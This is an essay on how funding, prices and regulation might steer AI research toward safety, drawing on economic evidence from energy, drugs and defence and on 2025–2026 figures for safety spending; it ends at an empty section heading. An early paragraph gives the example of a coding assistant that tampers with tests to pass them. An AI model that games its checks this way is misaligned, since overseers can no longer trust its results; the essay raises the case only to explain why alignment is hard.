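# Steering AI research toward safety: how far the evidence from energy, drugs and defence applies

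## What steering innovation means and what has been measured

Steering innovation means changing what research people do, rather than how much they do in total. A government steers research when it moves a tenth of its science budget from combustion engines to batteries, but not when it simply doubles the whole budget. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) cites a standard example from work by the economists Newell, Jaffe and Stavins. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears, the American department store, became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, its cost barely changed but it became much more efficient. Newell and his co-authors argue that higher energy prices led engineers to improve efficiency instead of cutting costs. Economists explain such cases with the theory of directed technical change, in which profits, prices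 and existing knowledge determine which technologies people improve.

In artificial intelligence, the choice is between capability research, which mainly makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which mainly reduces harm from AI systems at a given level of capability. Anyone who wants more safety research relative to capability research would like to know how much a given grant, tax or rule will change the balance. Economists have studied that kind of question mostly in energy, medicine and defence, so how well their findings apply to AI depends largely on how closely it resembles those fields.

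One kind of safety research, alignment, aims to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Developers shape a modern system's behaviour by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model scores well in training, rather than by writing out the behaviour line by line. This makes alignment hard, because a model can score well without having learned what its developers intended. For example, a coding assistant rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent such failures, evaluations that catch them, and ways to work out from the weights what a model is computing.

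AI security means protecting AI models, their weights and the computers they run on from theft, tampering and misuse. The weights are a computer file, so a thief who copies it gets the product of an expensive training run for free. Defensive AI tools instead protect people and other systems, for example by finding and repairing flaws in a hospital's software before an attacker finds them, or by detecting a disease outbreak early.

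### Push, pull and rules

A funder can push research by paying for it up front, through grants or public laboratories. It can pull research by raising what a successful result will earn, through higher prices, prizes or a promise to buy. Governments can also require or forbid something and leave companies to work out how to comply.

Push and pull differ mostly in who pays for failure. A grant-maker has to pick the project and pays whether or not it works. A buyer who promises to purchase a million doses of a vaccine pays nothing until the doses exist, but the inventor has to find the money to develop and make them.

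Pull also needs somebody who can pay. Acemoglu and Linn mention the economist Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on malaria because the people who suffer from it have little to spend on a cure. Safety research may have a similar problem, since many of the people a dangerous AI system could harm are not its customers.

In practice the categories overlap. The economist Amy Finkelstein, whose work Acemoglu and Linn also summarise, studied three changes in American vaccine policy: a 1986 fund that insured manufacturers against certain lawsuits, a 1991 official recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and a 1993 decision by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to cover influenza vaccination. The recommendation is close to a rule, Medicare's decision is a purchase, and the fund lowers manufacturers' costs. All three made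 vaccines more profitable, and significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against the relevant diseases followed. Environmental policy looks similar. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, describes a growing body of evidence that prices and regulations both influence innovation.

### The two-technology model

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identified two opposing forces on inventors. High prices draw them towards whatever is scarce, while large markets draw them towards whatever is abundant. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) applied the idea to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, using a model simple enough to follow step by step.

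The economy in this model makes one final good from two inputs, a clean one and a dirty one. Workers produce each input with machines that only that sector uses. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses a sector and tries to improve a randomly assigned machine there. If she succeeds, the machine's quality rises by a fixed percentage and she collects the profit on it for one period, under a patent. Because the improvement is a percentage, a success adds more to an advanced technology than to a backward one.

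They go where they expect the higher profit, so what matters is the ratio of expected profit from clean research (Πc) to expected profit from dirty research (Πd):

Πc / Πd = (ηc / ηd) × (pc / pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc / Ld) × (Ac / Ad)

A higher ratio means that clean research is more profitable relative to dirty research. The first factor is the ratio of the two sectors' η, the chance that a research attempt succeeds. It differs from 1 only if the science is harder in one sector than in the other. The remaining factors are economic.

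The price term compares p, the price of each input. A better machine earns its inventor more when its output sells for more. The number α measures how much machines contribute to production. It lies between 0 and 1, so the exponent is larger than 1 and price differences have a more than proportional effect. The scarcer input costs more and normally comes from the less advanced sector, so the price term gives inventors some extra incentive to work in that sector.

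The market-size term compares L, the number of workers in each sector. A sector with more workers uses more machines, so the inventor of a better machine for that sector sells more copies. When the two inputs can replace each other, workers gather in the more productive sector, and the market-size term then increases the reward for innovating there.

The existing-knowledge term compares the sectors by A, the average quality of their machines at the end of the previous period. It also favours the leading sector, because scientists build on what already exists.

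Prices and employment depend on technology. When Acemoglu and colleagues solve for them, the ratio reduces to the success rates, a small correction for the current period's progress, and the knowledge gap raised to a power, (Ac / Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1)). The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily users swap one input for the other when relative prices change. When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and research flows to the technology that is already ahead.

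In an invented example, α is one third, ε is 3, research is equally hard in both sectors, and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. Clean research then earns about 40 per cent of what dirty research earns (ignoring the small correction), so a subsidy has to add roughly 150 per cent to clean profits before scientists will switch to clean research. If clean machines are only a quarter as good, the subsidy has to exceed 500 per cent. With close enough substitutes, a government can eventually withdraw the subsidy, because the clean technology catches up and attracts research unaided. With complements (ε below 1), research goes to the less advanced technology even without a subsidy.

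Two features of the model matter when applying it elsewhere. First, the form of the subsidy is irrelevant. Acemoglu and colleagues get identical results whether the government tops up clean profits, pays part of the cost of clean research or taxes dirty profits, so push and pull are equivalent in the model. A tax on the polluting product works differently. The best policy in the model uses a carbon tax mainly to limit current emissions and research subsidies to redirect research, because a carbon tax high enough to do both would distort the economy more than necessary. Second, the number of scientists is fixed, so every scientist who takes up clean research has left dirty research. Clean research therefore gains scientists only through steering in the model, whereas real industries can also hire more.

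### The benchmark measurements

Economists usually report the response of research as an elasticity of innovation, the percentage change in inventive output that follows a 1 per cent change in a price, market size or budget. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in price leads to about 5 per cent more inventions.

Elasticities are hard to estimate credibly because good products create large markets. A correlation between market size and invention may therefore reflect the effect of invention on market size. To avoid this problem, researchers look for changes in prices or demand that the inventors did not cause.

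Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied whether energy prices affect innovation. He compared the price of energy with energy patents' share of all American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes both the oil shocks and the later fall in prices. He also used citations between patents to measure how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors. Prices and knowledge both had strongly significant positive effects on innovation, and leaving out the knowledge measure makes the effect of prices look too small. This gives some support to the model, which includes existing knowledge as a separate term.

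Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, over 30 years. A 10 per cent rise in average energy prices over the previous five years went with 3.4 per cent more green innovations and a 4.8 per cent higher ratio of green to non-green innovations (elasticities of 0.34 and 0.48). The ratio is the better measure of steering, and its larger rise suggests that green work replaced some non-green work.

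In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) sorted car companies' patents from 80 countries, over several decades, into dirty ones (the internal combustion engine) and clean ones (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles). Companies that faced higher fuel prices, taxes included, tended to produce more clean innovation and less dirty innovation. The drop in dirty innovation suggests that research changed direction, since an overall expansion of research would not have reduced dirty patents. Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence, the tendency of research to continue where knowledge, tools and skills already exist. Both a company's own past innovation and the work of others around it influenced what it invented next.

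The drug study has the cleverest design. Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the baby-boom generation, which shrank the market for drugs that young people take and enlarged it for drugs that middle-aged people take. They divided drugs into 33 categories and counted approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in five-year periods from 1970 to 2000. To measure market size, they used a household survey from 1996 to 1998 to find the share of income that people of each age spend on each category. They held those shares fixed and let only the size and income of each age group vary, so a successful new drug could have little effect on the measured size of its own market.

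A 1 per cent larger potential market brought 3.82 per cent more approvals of non-generic drugs. The standard error is 1.15, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 6.1. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, a stricter test of novelty, the estimated increase was 3.54 per cent, with a standard error of 1.19.

The estimate that a 1 per cent larger potential market brings 4 per cent more new drugs is too high for most purposes, because "potential" market size counts only demography. In a separate survey of doctors' visits, Acemoglu and Linn found that the actual use of drugs also rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the potential market. The elasticity relative to the market companies faced in practice is therefore close to 1, which is the figure to use for other fields. Their plausibility check is consistent with this. In an average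 category, a 2.5 per cent larger market brings about one extra drug and is worth some $1.5 billion in sales over fifteen years, against a development cost of around $800 million.

The estimate barely changes (3.86) when Acemoglu and Linn control for research grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, so the companies were probably not just following public money. But it falls to 1.81, with a standard error of 1.61, if every category counts equally instead of in proportion to spending. Excluding antibiotics, one of the 33 categories, reduces it to 1.72, with a standard error of 2.01. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the result deserves some caution.

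| Study | Data | What changed | Response | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popp | US patents, 1970–1994 | Energy prices | More energy-saving innovation, strongly significant | Depends on measuring existing knowledge well |
| Ley and colleagues | Patents by industry, 18 OECD countries, 30 years | Energy prices over the previous five years | 0.34 for green innovations; 0.48 for the green to non-green ratio | Effect grows with the time allowed |
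| Aghion and colleagues | Car-industry patents, 80 countries | Fuel prices including tax | More clean and less dirty innovation | Past patenting also shapes the direction |
| Acemoglu and Linn | FDA approvals, 33 drug categories, 1970–2000 | Potential market, through ageing | 3.82 (standard error 1.15); about 1 for the actual market | Not significant unweighted or without antibiotics |

### What an elasticity leaves out

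An elasticity describes the effect of small changes around the conditions in which the data were collected, and it can be badly wrong outside them. Taken literally, an elasticity of 3.82 implies that doubling a drug's potential market multiplies new approvals by fourteen, which is not credible. Proposals to raise safety research several times over involve at least a doubling, so the published elasticities can help predict the effects of the first increases but are of little use for the later ones.

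The drug estimate also concerns the mix of research more than its amount. Acemoglu and Linn compare categories within the same period, which removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered approvals in all categories. When they drop that adjustment, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls from 3.82 to 0.22. They point out that part of the fall comes from unrelated changes over time, but it is also consistent with companies shifting between diseases far more readily than they expand research as a whole. That is encouraging for steering, but less so for someone who hopes to add safety research without reducing capability research.

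Each patent or approved drug counts as one unit of output, but its benefit may be huge or nil. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that the extra drugs developed in response to a larger market may be less valuable than the ones companies would have developed anyway. Safety research has a worse version of this problem, because its most common countable output is the paper, and the number of alignment papers could double without making AI systems any safer.

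A larger market may also lead to more finished products without leading to more of the science behind them. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied Medicare Part D, which extended Medicare to prescription drugs and so enlarged the market for some medicines much more than for others. They found no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research in the decade after the programme began. This suggests that pull incentives work for products close to market and have less effect on earlier research. Much of alignment research is still on basic questions, which is a reason to expect more from grants there than from prizes or purchases.

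All these studies assume that an observer can tell the two directions apart. This is fairly easy with engines, because a patent on a hydrogen car looks nothing like one on a fuel injector. It is harder with drugs. Viagra, for example, came out of research on high blood pressure and angina. An AI technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so it is not obvious whether to count it as safety or capabilities research.

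### What would have to be true of AI

For the measured elasticities to carry over, AI would have to meet roughly these conditions:

- Somebody must be willing, or obliged, to pay more for a safer system, or there is no price for a policy to change.
- Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, must respond to modest changes in profit even while they race one another.
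- Researchers and computing power must be able to move from capability work to safety work without losing most of their usefulness.
- The inventor of a safety technique must be able to keep a fair part of its value, as the scientist in the model does through her patent.
- Funders and regulators must be able to distinguish safety research from capability research well enough to reward the right one.
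- Progress in safety must not bring an equal amount of progress in capability with it, since a subsidy would then advance both.
- Safety and capability must compete for research in something like the way clean and dirty energy do, because the model's predictions change when the two are complements.
- The change in incentives must be of a size that the existing studies have observed.
- The response must arrive in time, which is not a given when a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval.

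Some kinds of safety work will do better against this list than others. Defensive AI tools probably come closest to the drug market, since a hospital or bank can buy a product that repairs its software and can see roughly what it is getting. AI security has a natural customer in the developer, which loses property if someone steals its model weights. Alignment fits less neatly, because a developer earns something from it when customers want an assistant that follows their instructions correctly, but the benefit of avoiding a rare and very large accident goes mostly to people who never pay the developer.

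## Who pays for AI research

A government that pays for most of a field's research can change the field's direction by moving its own budget. If it pays for only a few per cent, it has to change how others spend their money. The state paid for a large part of the research in several of the fields that economists have measured, but it pays for very little AI research.

In the mid-1960s, the American government funded about two thirds of all research and development in the country, according to the National Science Foundation, and defence was the largest part of that. The government was also the first big customer for integrated circuits. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) estimates that it bought all the integrated circuits American companies sold in 1962, and still bought 37 per cent in 1968. The public share is smaller in biomedicine, where federal agencies paid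 for about a quarter of American medical and health research in 2020, according to an estimate by Research!America, an advocacy group.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Federal contracts and grants for AI came to $5.9 billion in 2024, about 2 per cent of that figure, and to about $20.4 billion over the whole of 2013–2024.

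Even 2 per cent probably overstates the government's influence on AI itself. Grants made up $5.05 billion of the 2024 total, and about 42 per cent of grant money came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which presumably wants AI mostly for medicine. Private investment also includes more than research, since AI companies spend some of it on salespeople and on serving customers.

### Capital expenditure and contract ceilings

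The largest sums in AI go on data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure that four companies have told investors they plan for 2026. By late October Amazon planned $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, or $720–740 billion together. Their plans in January totalled about $640 billion, and the increase since then is more than thirteen times the value of all federal AI awards in 2024.

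Capital expenditure is a poor measure of research, because the same chips run experiments, train models and serve customers, and some of the money builds ordinary cloud services. Adding it to private investment would count some of the same activity twice, because investors fund AI developers, who rent computers from the cloud companies that build the data centres.

Contract figures can make public funding of AI research look larger than it is. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, reports a "potential value" of $91.8 billion for federal AI contracts that began between September 2023 and March 2026. Potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option and placed every order the contracts allow. Most of it is in contracts under which agencies price each order separately and may never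 place it. The government had obligated (legally committed) only $7.2 billion, or 8 per cent of the potential value.

Much of the $7.2 billion is probably not research either. Denford and his co-authors selected contracts whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so a large software or consulting contract counts in full if its description mentions AI once. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 per cent of the potential value. Stanford HAI counted more narrowly, including money only from the point at which AI work first appears in an award, and found $810 million of contracts and similar agreements in 2024. The two figures cover different periods, so part of the gap may be real growth.

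### How far a billion dollars goes

Suppose a field spends S a year in total, of which A goes to the kind of work a funder favours. The funder adds g. Crowding out means that some of the new money replaces money others would have spent on the same work, and c is the fraction replaced. The favoured work therefore gains only g(1 − c), which we can call n. If the replaced money leaves the field, the favoured share goes from A/S to (A + n)/(S + n), a change of

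n(1 − A/S) / (S + n)

This is close to g(1 − c)/S when the favoured work is a small part of the field and the new money is small compared with S. The table applies the exact formula to a gift of $1 billion a year, starting from a favoured share of zero. The academic field is a hypothetical example.

| Field | Size (S) | New share, no crowding out | New share, half crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies, 2026 | $730 billion | 0.14% | 0.07% |
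| Federal AI grants, 2024 | $5.05 billion | 17% | 9% |
| A small academic field | $200 million | 83% | 71% |

The same $1 billion gift would be a very small share of the field's funding in the first row and most of it in the last. The approximation fails in the last row, where it gives a share of 500 per cent. A field of $200 million also could not hire enough competent people to spend another $1 billion well in the first year.

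The relevant row depends on the funder's aim. For a funder who wants to change the balance of effort inside frontier developers, the comparison is with hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Even if only half the capital expenditure supported research, $1 billion would move safety's share by 0.27 percentage points. But a funder who wants to answer a particular alignment question needs to compare the gift with current spending on that question, which may be a few million dollars.

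Crowding out can also be worse than wasteful. If a developer cuts its own safety team because a government has started paying for the same tests, it may spend the savings on capability research. If crowding out is complete (c = 1) and all the savings go to capability research, the safety grant increases capability spending by its full amount and leaves total safety spending unchanged.

### Evidence on crowding out

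The best-known evidence from defence suggests the opposite. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied industries across the OECD and companies in France. Governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, they used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on geopolitics than on an industry's prospects. They found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to roughly 5 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry or company. Economists call this crowding in, and it makes c negative in the formula.

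That elasticity of about 0.5 doesn't transfer directly to AI. It implies that an extra public dollar brings in private dollars equal to half the ratio of private to public spending. That is a believable $1.50 where companies spend three times as much as the government, but an implausible figure of about $24 in AI, where private investment is nearly fifty times federal awards. Defence suppliers also had a reason to add their own money, because the government that paid for the early research would often buy the finished product, and most alignment research has no such buyer.

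I expect crowding out to vary a lot within safety research. Developers already have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions, so public money for that work probably replaces some of their own spending. Fewer private funders support work on failures that are rare, distant or embarrassing to the developer, so public money has less private funding to displace there.

Public money may also change the direction of research. Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, examined 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. They scored each patent by the number of citation chains, running from the oldest patents to the newest, that pass through it. A patent scores highly if much of the later field descends from it, even when few patents cite it directly. Government-funded patents scored 224 per cent higher on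 average than others. In an estimate that distinguished two kinds of public support, patents owned by government agencies scored 634 per cent higher, and government-funded patents by outside contractors and universities scored 57 per cent higher.

The advantage was largest early on and, in the main estimate, shrank with each step along the citation chain, reaching zero after about 31 steps as private companies took over. This suggests that public money influences a technology's direction most before a commercial market exists, and so would have more influence on the younger parts of safety research.

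The size of the effect is much less certain than its sign. When Iori and colleagues used the defence-budget method to rule out that governments simply pick promising areas, the estimated effect became implausibly large, equivalent to multiplying a patent's score by about 10²⁰. Government-funded patents also generally did worse than others on ordinary citation counts. The data stop in 2019 and centre on speech recognition, so they are weak evidence about the companies that now train frontier models.

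### Funding companies that are racing

In the two-technology model, a subsidy works because scientists go where profits are higher. Companies racing for a very large prize may respond differently. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down.

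When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies shift effort from safety to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them too, so above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Two companies can each build AGI. The winner gains 100 if all goes well, but each company loses 200 if there is a catastrophe. With a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, even a company certain to win expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But a company that stays out while its rival continues expects −80, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the gain. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 30 − 80 = −50. It would still join if its entry raised the risk of catastrophe to anything below 52 per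 cent.

In this model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They lower the risk of catastrophe if the number of companies is below the threshold but raise it if the number is above, so a general subsidy to a crowded field would make the risk worse. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capability.

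Other models support the worry that funding safety research will not stop a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the risk rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds safety, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI.

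Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar problem with illustrative numbers. Three racing developers each use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety and are assumed to face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to 25 per cent for all three lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent, whereas a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The comparison depends heavily on another assumption, that five times as much computing power speeds up safety learning by only about 60 per cent. If safety research responds more strongly to money than that, funding it will look more effective.

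*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing companies may rush to deploy when being first is an advantage, but may also wait for rivals to run the experiments and reveal the dangers. None of these models has had an empirical test comparable to the drug or energy studies, so they are more useful for identifying ways a subsidy could backfire than for predicting its effect.

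### Procurement, computing power and conditions

Governments can also steer research as customers. Federal purchases of integrated circuits gave the government influence because at first there were hardly any other buyers. The $7.2 billion that Denford and colleagues found is just under $3 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of the four companies' capital expenditure. Buying general-purpose AI will therefore not give the federal government similar influence over frontier developers. Buying defensive AI tools is more promising, because a government that promised to buy software-repair tools for every public hospital could be the largest customer in that market.

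Providing computing power is another way to steer AI research, but making it cheaper for everyone may not improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that the effect depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more computing power. The model supports targeted help, such as helping the most safety-conscious developer, or helping a single developer enough to discourage risky competition from the rest. Reserving computing power for outside safety researchers avoids some of this problem, because it does not directly fund competition between developers. However, Stanford HAI reports that private owners hold most large-scale AI computing capacity, so a government would have to build its own, rent it, or persuade developers to share.

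A more ambitious option is a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public entrant can improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly because private competitors become more careful in response. The project would need to be a credible competitor to have that effect, which implies a budget closer to those of wartime and space programmes than to existing AI grants.

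A government can use contract conditions to influence more of a company's work than it pays for. It might buy only from developers that secure their model weights or let outside evaluators test their systems, and the requirement could cover the whole company. But a company will accept only if the contract is worth more to it than complying would cost. If suppliers kept a fifth of the current $3 billion a year as profit, together they would earn about $600 million. That may be enough to pay for better security or regular testing, and hopes of larger orders could make suppliers more willing to accept conditions. But profits of that size are very unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to give up its competitive position. Unlike a legal duty, a contract condition also does not bind companies that decline to sell to the government.

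The buyer's conditions may also work against safety. Early in 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. According to Denford and colleagues, this effectively ended its work with the rest of the federal government as well.

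## Safety spending against development spending

Charities, governments and AI developers pay for safety research. Charities expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly $1 for every $400 that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan in capital expenditure. The gap is much narrower inside Anthropic, where safety gets about one unit of research compute (computing power for experiments and training) for every 16 that go to other research. The two ratios measure different things, and neither is enough to work out how much good another dollar of safety funding would do.

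### Charities

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, with what each gave in 2025 and will probably give in 2026. The table uses the 1 November edition, and its totals are sums of the listed amounts.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate, with no public list of grants |
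| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring materials since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit, including some other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Target, with over $60m raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants recommended in the main round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Mostly estimates and part-year figures |
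| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

The 2026 total contains a lot of guesswork. More than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its planned $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, so some will probably go to biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks. This is separate from the $1 billion in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which covers grants to every cause in 2025. By November, Manifund could identify about $530 million in recent Coefficient grants, including $160 million to one organisation, Resolution.

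The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI developer OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. If we count only the $130 million for the foundation and only the identified grants for Coefficient, the total for all thirteen funders falls to about $1.26 billion.

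Estimates for a single funder can also change a lot within months. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for the year by doubling the first-half rise in a running total on Longview's website. The November edition gives $200 million.

Some money appears twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this does not change the overall picture, and the table supports that view, since the 2026 total would fall by only 7 per cent even if every dollar from the seven smaller funders were a repeat. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates Western AI safety philanthropy at $250–600 million a year and expects it to go well beyond $1 billion next year. That range fits Manifund's total for 2025 but is far below what Manifund expects for 2026.

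### Governments

In October 2026 the British government announced around £600 million ($800 million) of AI funding. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, £120 million of this (about $160 million) is extra money for the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* explains that the institute tests the most powerful models before developers release them. The extra £120 million is about the size of Coefficient's one grant to Resolution.

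Nearly half of the £600 million package, £295 million, pays for defences against disease and cyberattacks. About £200 million more goes to robotics investment, a chip design academy, regional mayors and other items that hardly count as safety research. Counting the whole package as safety spending therefore overstates the money for testing and alignment about fivefold.

Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models. Other governments presumably spend less on this work, so adding their spending would not make the figure many times larger.

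Gifts in kind need separate treatment. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes up to £300 million of backing for the new laboratory, but only £100 million is public money. The rest is credits for using AI models, access to advanced models and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic. A credit may cost the developer much less than its face value, and the laboratory cannot pay salaries with it. The chip maker Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years. None of this is in the totals above.

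### Developers

Much safety research happens inside the companies that build the models, where outsiders can rarely see the budget. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular reporting on how developers divide their computing power. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. Safety's share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out.

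AI-run research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12 per cent of half the total already equals safety's 6 per cent share of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety got only 4 per cent of the remaining three quarters. One likely reason for this lower share is that the remainder includes large training runs. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) notes that safety research, here including alignment, evaluation and interpretability (working out what a model is computing), usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model.

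Anthropic calls its figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. However, the figures are self-reported and cover one company for one week, and starting or stopping a large training run can change the total substantially. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such measurements and wants other developers to publish comparable ones. Without those, nobody can tell whether 6 per cent is typical.

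A rough conversion into dollars allows a comparison with charitable funding. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power, including for serving customers, would double from about $3 billion to $6 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. If research takes between a third and a half of the $6 billion, 6 per cent of the research part is $120–180 million a quarter, or about $500–700 million a year. On that assumption, Anthropic alone spends about as much on computing power for safety, excluding safety researchers' pay, as all the charities in the table gave in 2025.

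### How the denominator changes the ratio

All the ratios below are arithmetic from published figures, and several of those figures are estimates.

| Safety resources | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Expected charitable giving, 2026 ($1.85bn) | Capital expenditure of four companies, 2026 (about $730bn) | 1 to 400 |
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute ($160m) | Anthropic's operating expenses last year (over $12bn) | 1 to 75 |
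| Expected charitable giving, 2026 ($1.85bn) | OpenAI's expected spending on computing power, 2026 ($50bn) | 1 to 27 |
| Anthropic's research compute for safety | The rest of its research compute | 1 to 16 |
| Anthropic's AI-run research on safety | The rest of its AI-run research | 1 to 7 |

The ratio of 1 to 400 shows that charities could not compete with the industry for chips and data centres, but it is a bad guide to the balance of research. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Data centres also last for years, whereas a grant for salaries is spent within the year.

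The ratio of 1 to 16 is the better measure of a developer's priorities, because computing power is scarce inside AI developers and managers have to choose which team gets it. The ratio of 1 to 75 is more useful for judging whether a public institute can keep up with the companies it tests, although the institute has other funding and does not need to train frontier models.

The comparison also depends on the period chosen. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* describes £1.6 billion for AI over four years from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. If the AI Security Institute also spreads its extra £120 million over four years, the ratio of its money to UKRI's is about 1 to 13. If it spends the money in one year, the ratio for that year is about 1 to 3.

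### Does a small ratio make extra money valuable?

A ratio of 1 to 400 looks like a strong reason to give to safety research, but the argument needs more than the ratio. Most versions of it rely on diminishing returns, the idea that the first projects a field pays for are better than the later ones. A simple way to write this down is

V = k ln(S)

where V is the value of a year's safety research, S is spending on it and k is a constant. Each doubling of spending adds the same value, so an extra dollar adds k/S. An extra $100 million adds about 0.16k when the field spends $566 million, as charities did in 2025, but only 0.05k when it spends $1.85 billion. The same gift would therefore do about a third as much good in 2026 as in 2025.

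This calculation leaves out capital expenditure, although the danger presumably grows as capability research grows. If safety spending matters relative to development spending, D, then V = k ln(S/D). This equals k ln(S) − k ln(D), so an extra dollar for safety still adds k/S. A larger D makes the world more dangerous but does not make the next safety dollar more productive.

D matters more if safety methods work only once a developer spends some minimum share of its resources on them. Extra money would then achieve little when spending is far below the minimum and a great deal when it is just short of it, so a very small ratio would be a reason against a small gift. I don't know of good evidence for any particular minimum, so I would put more weight on the size of the field and the quality of its unfunded projects than on the ratio.

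Safety's low share of spending can also mean that safety research is cheap. If a researcher can test an idea on a small model in an afternoon, a thousand times as many chips will not make her a thousand times as productive.

### Staff and compute

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A share of compute can therefore understate the effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that helps to show by how much:

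progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The model describes progress in AI software generally, so applying it to safety research is a further assumption. Labour in the model can be human or AI. If a hypothetical developer gave safety 6 per cent of its compute and 15 per cent of its researchers, safety would have about 1 unit of combined effort for every 9 in other research. Counting compute alone, the ratio would be about 1 to 16.

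In the same model, doubling a safety team's compute without adding staff raises its progress by 37 per cent. Doubling the staff alone raises it by 46 per cent, and doubling both doubles progress. If safety research depends less on compute than in the model, for example with an exponent of 0.2, doubling compute alone raises progress by only 15 per cent. A funder offering compute credits should therefore check that the recipients have enough people to use them.

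### How much money the field can absorb

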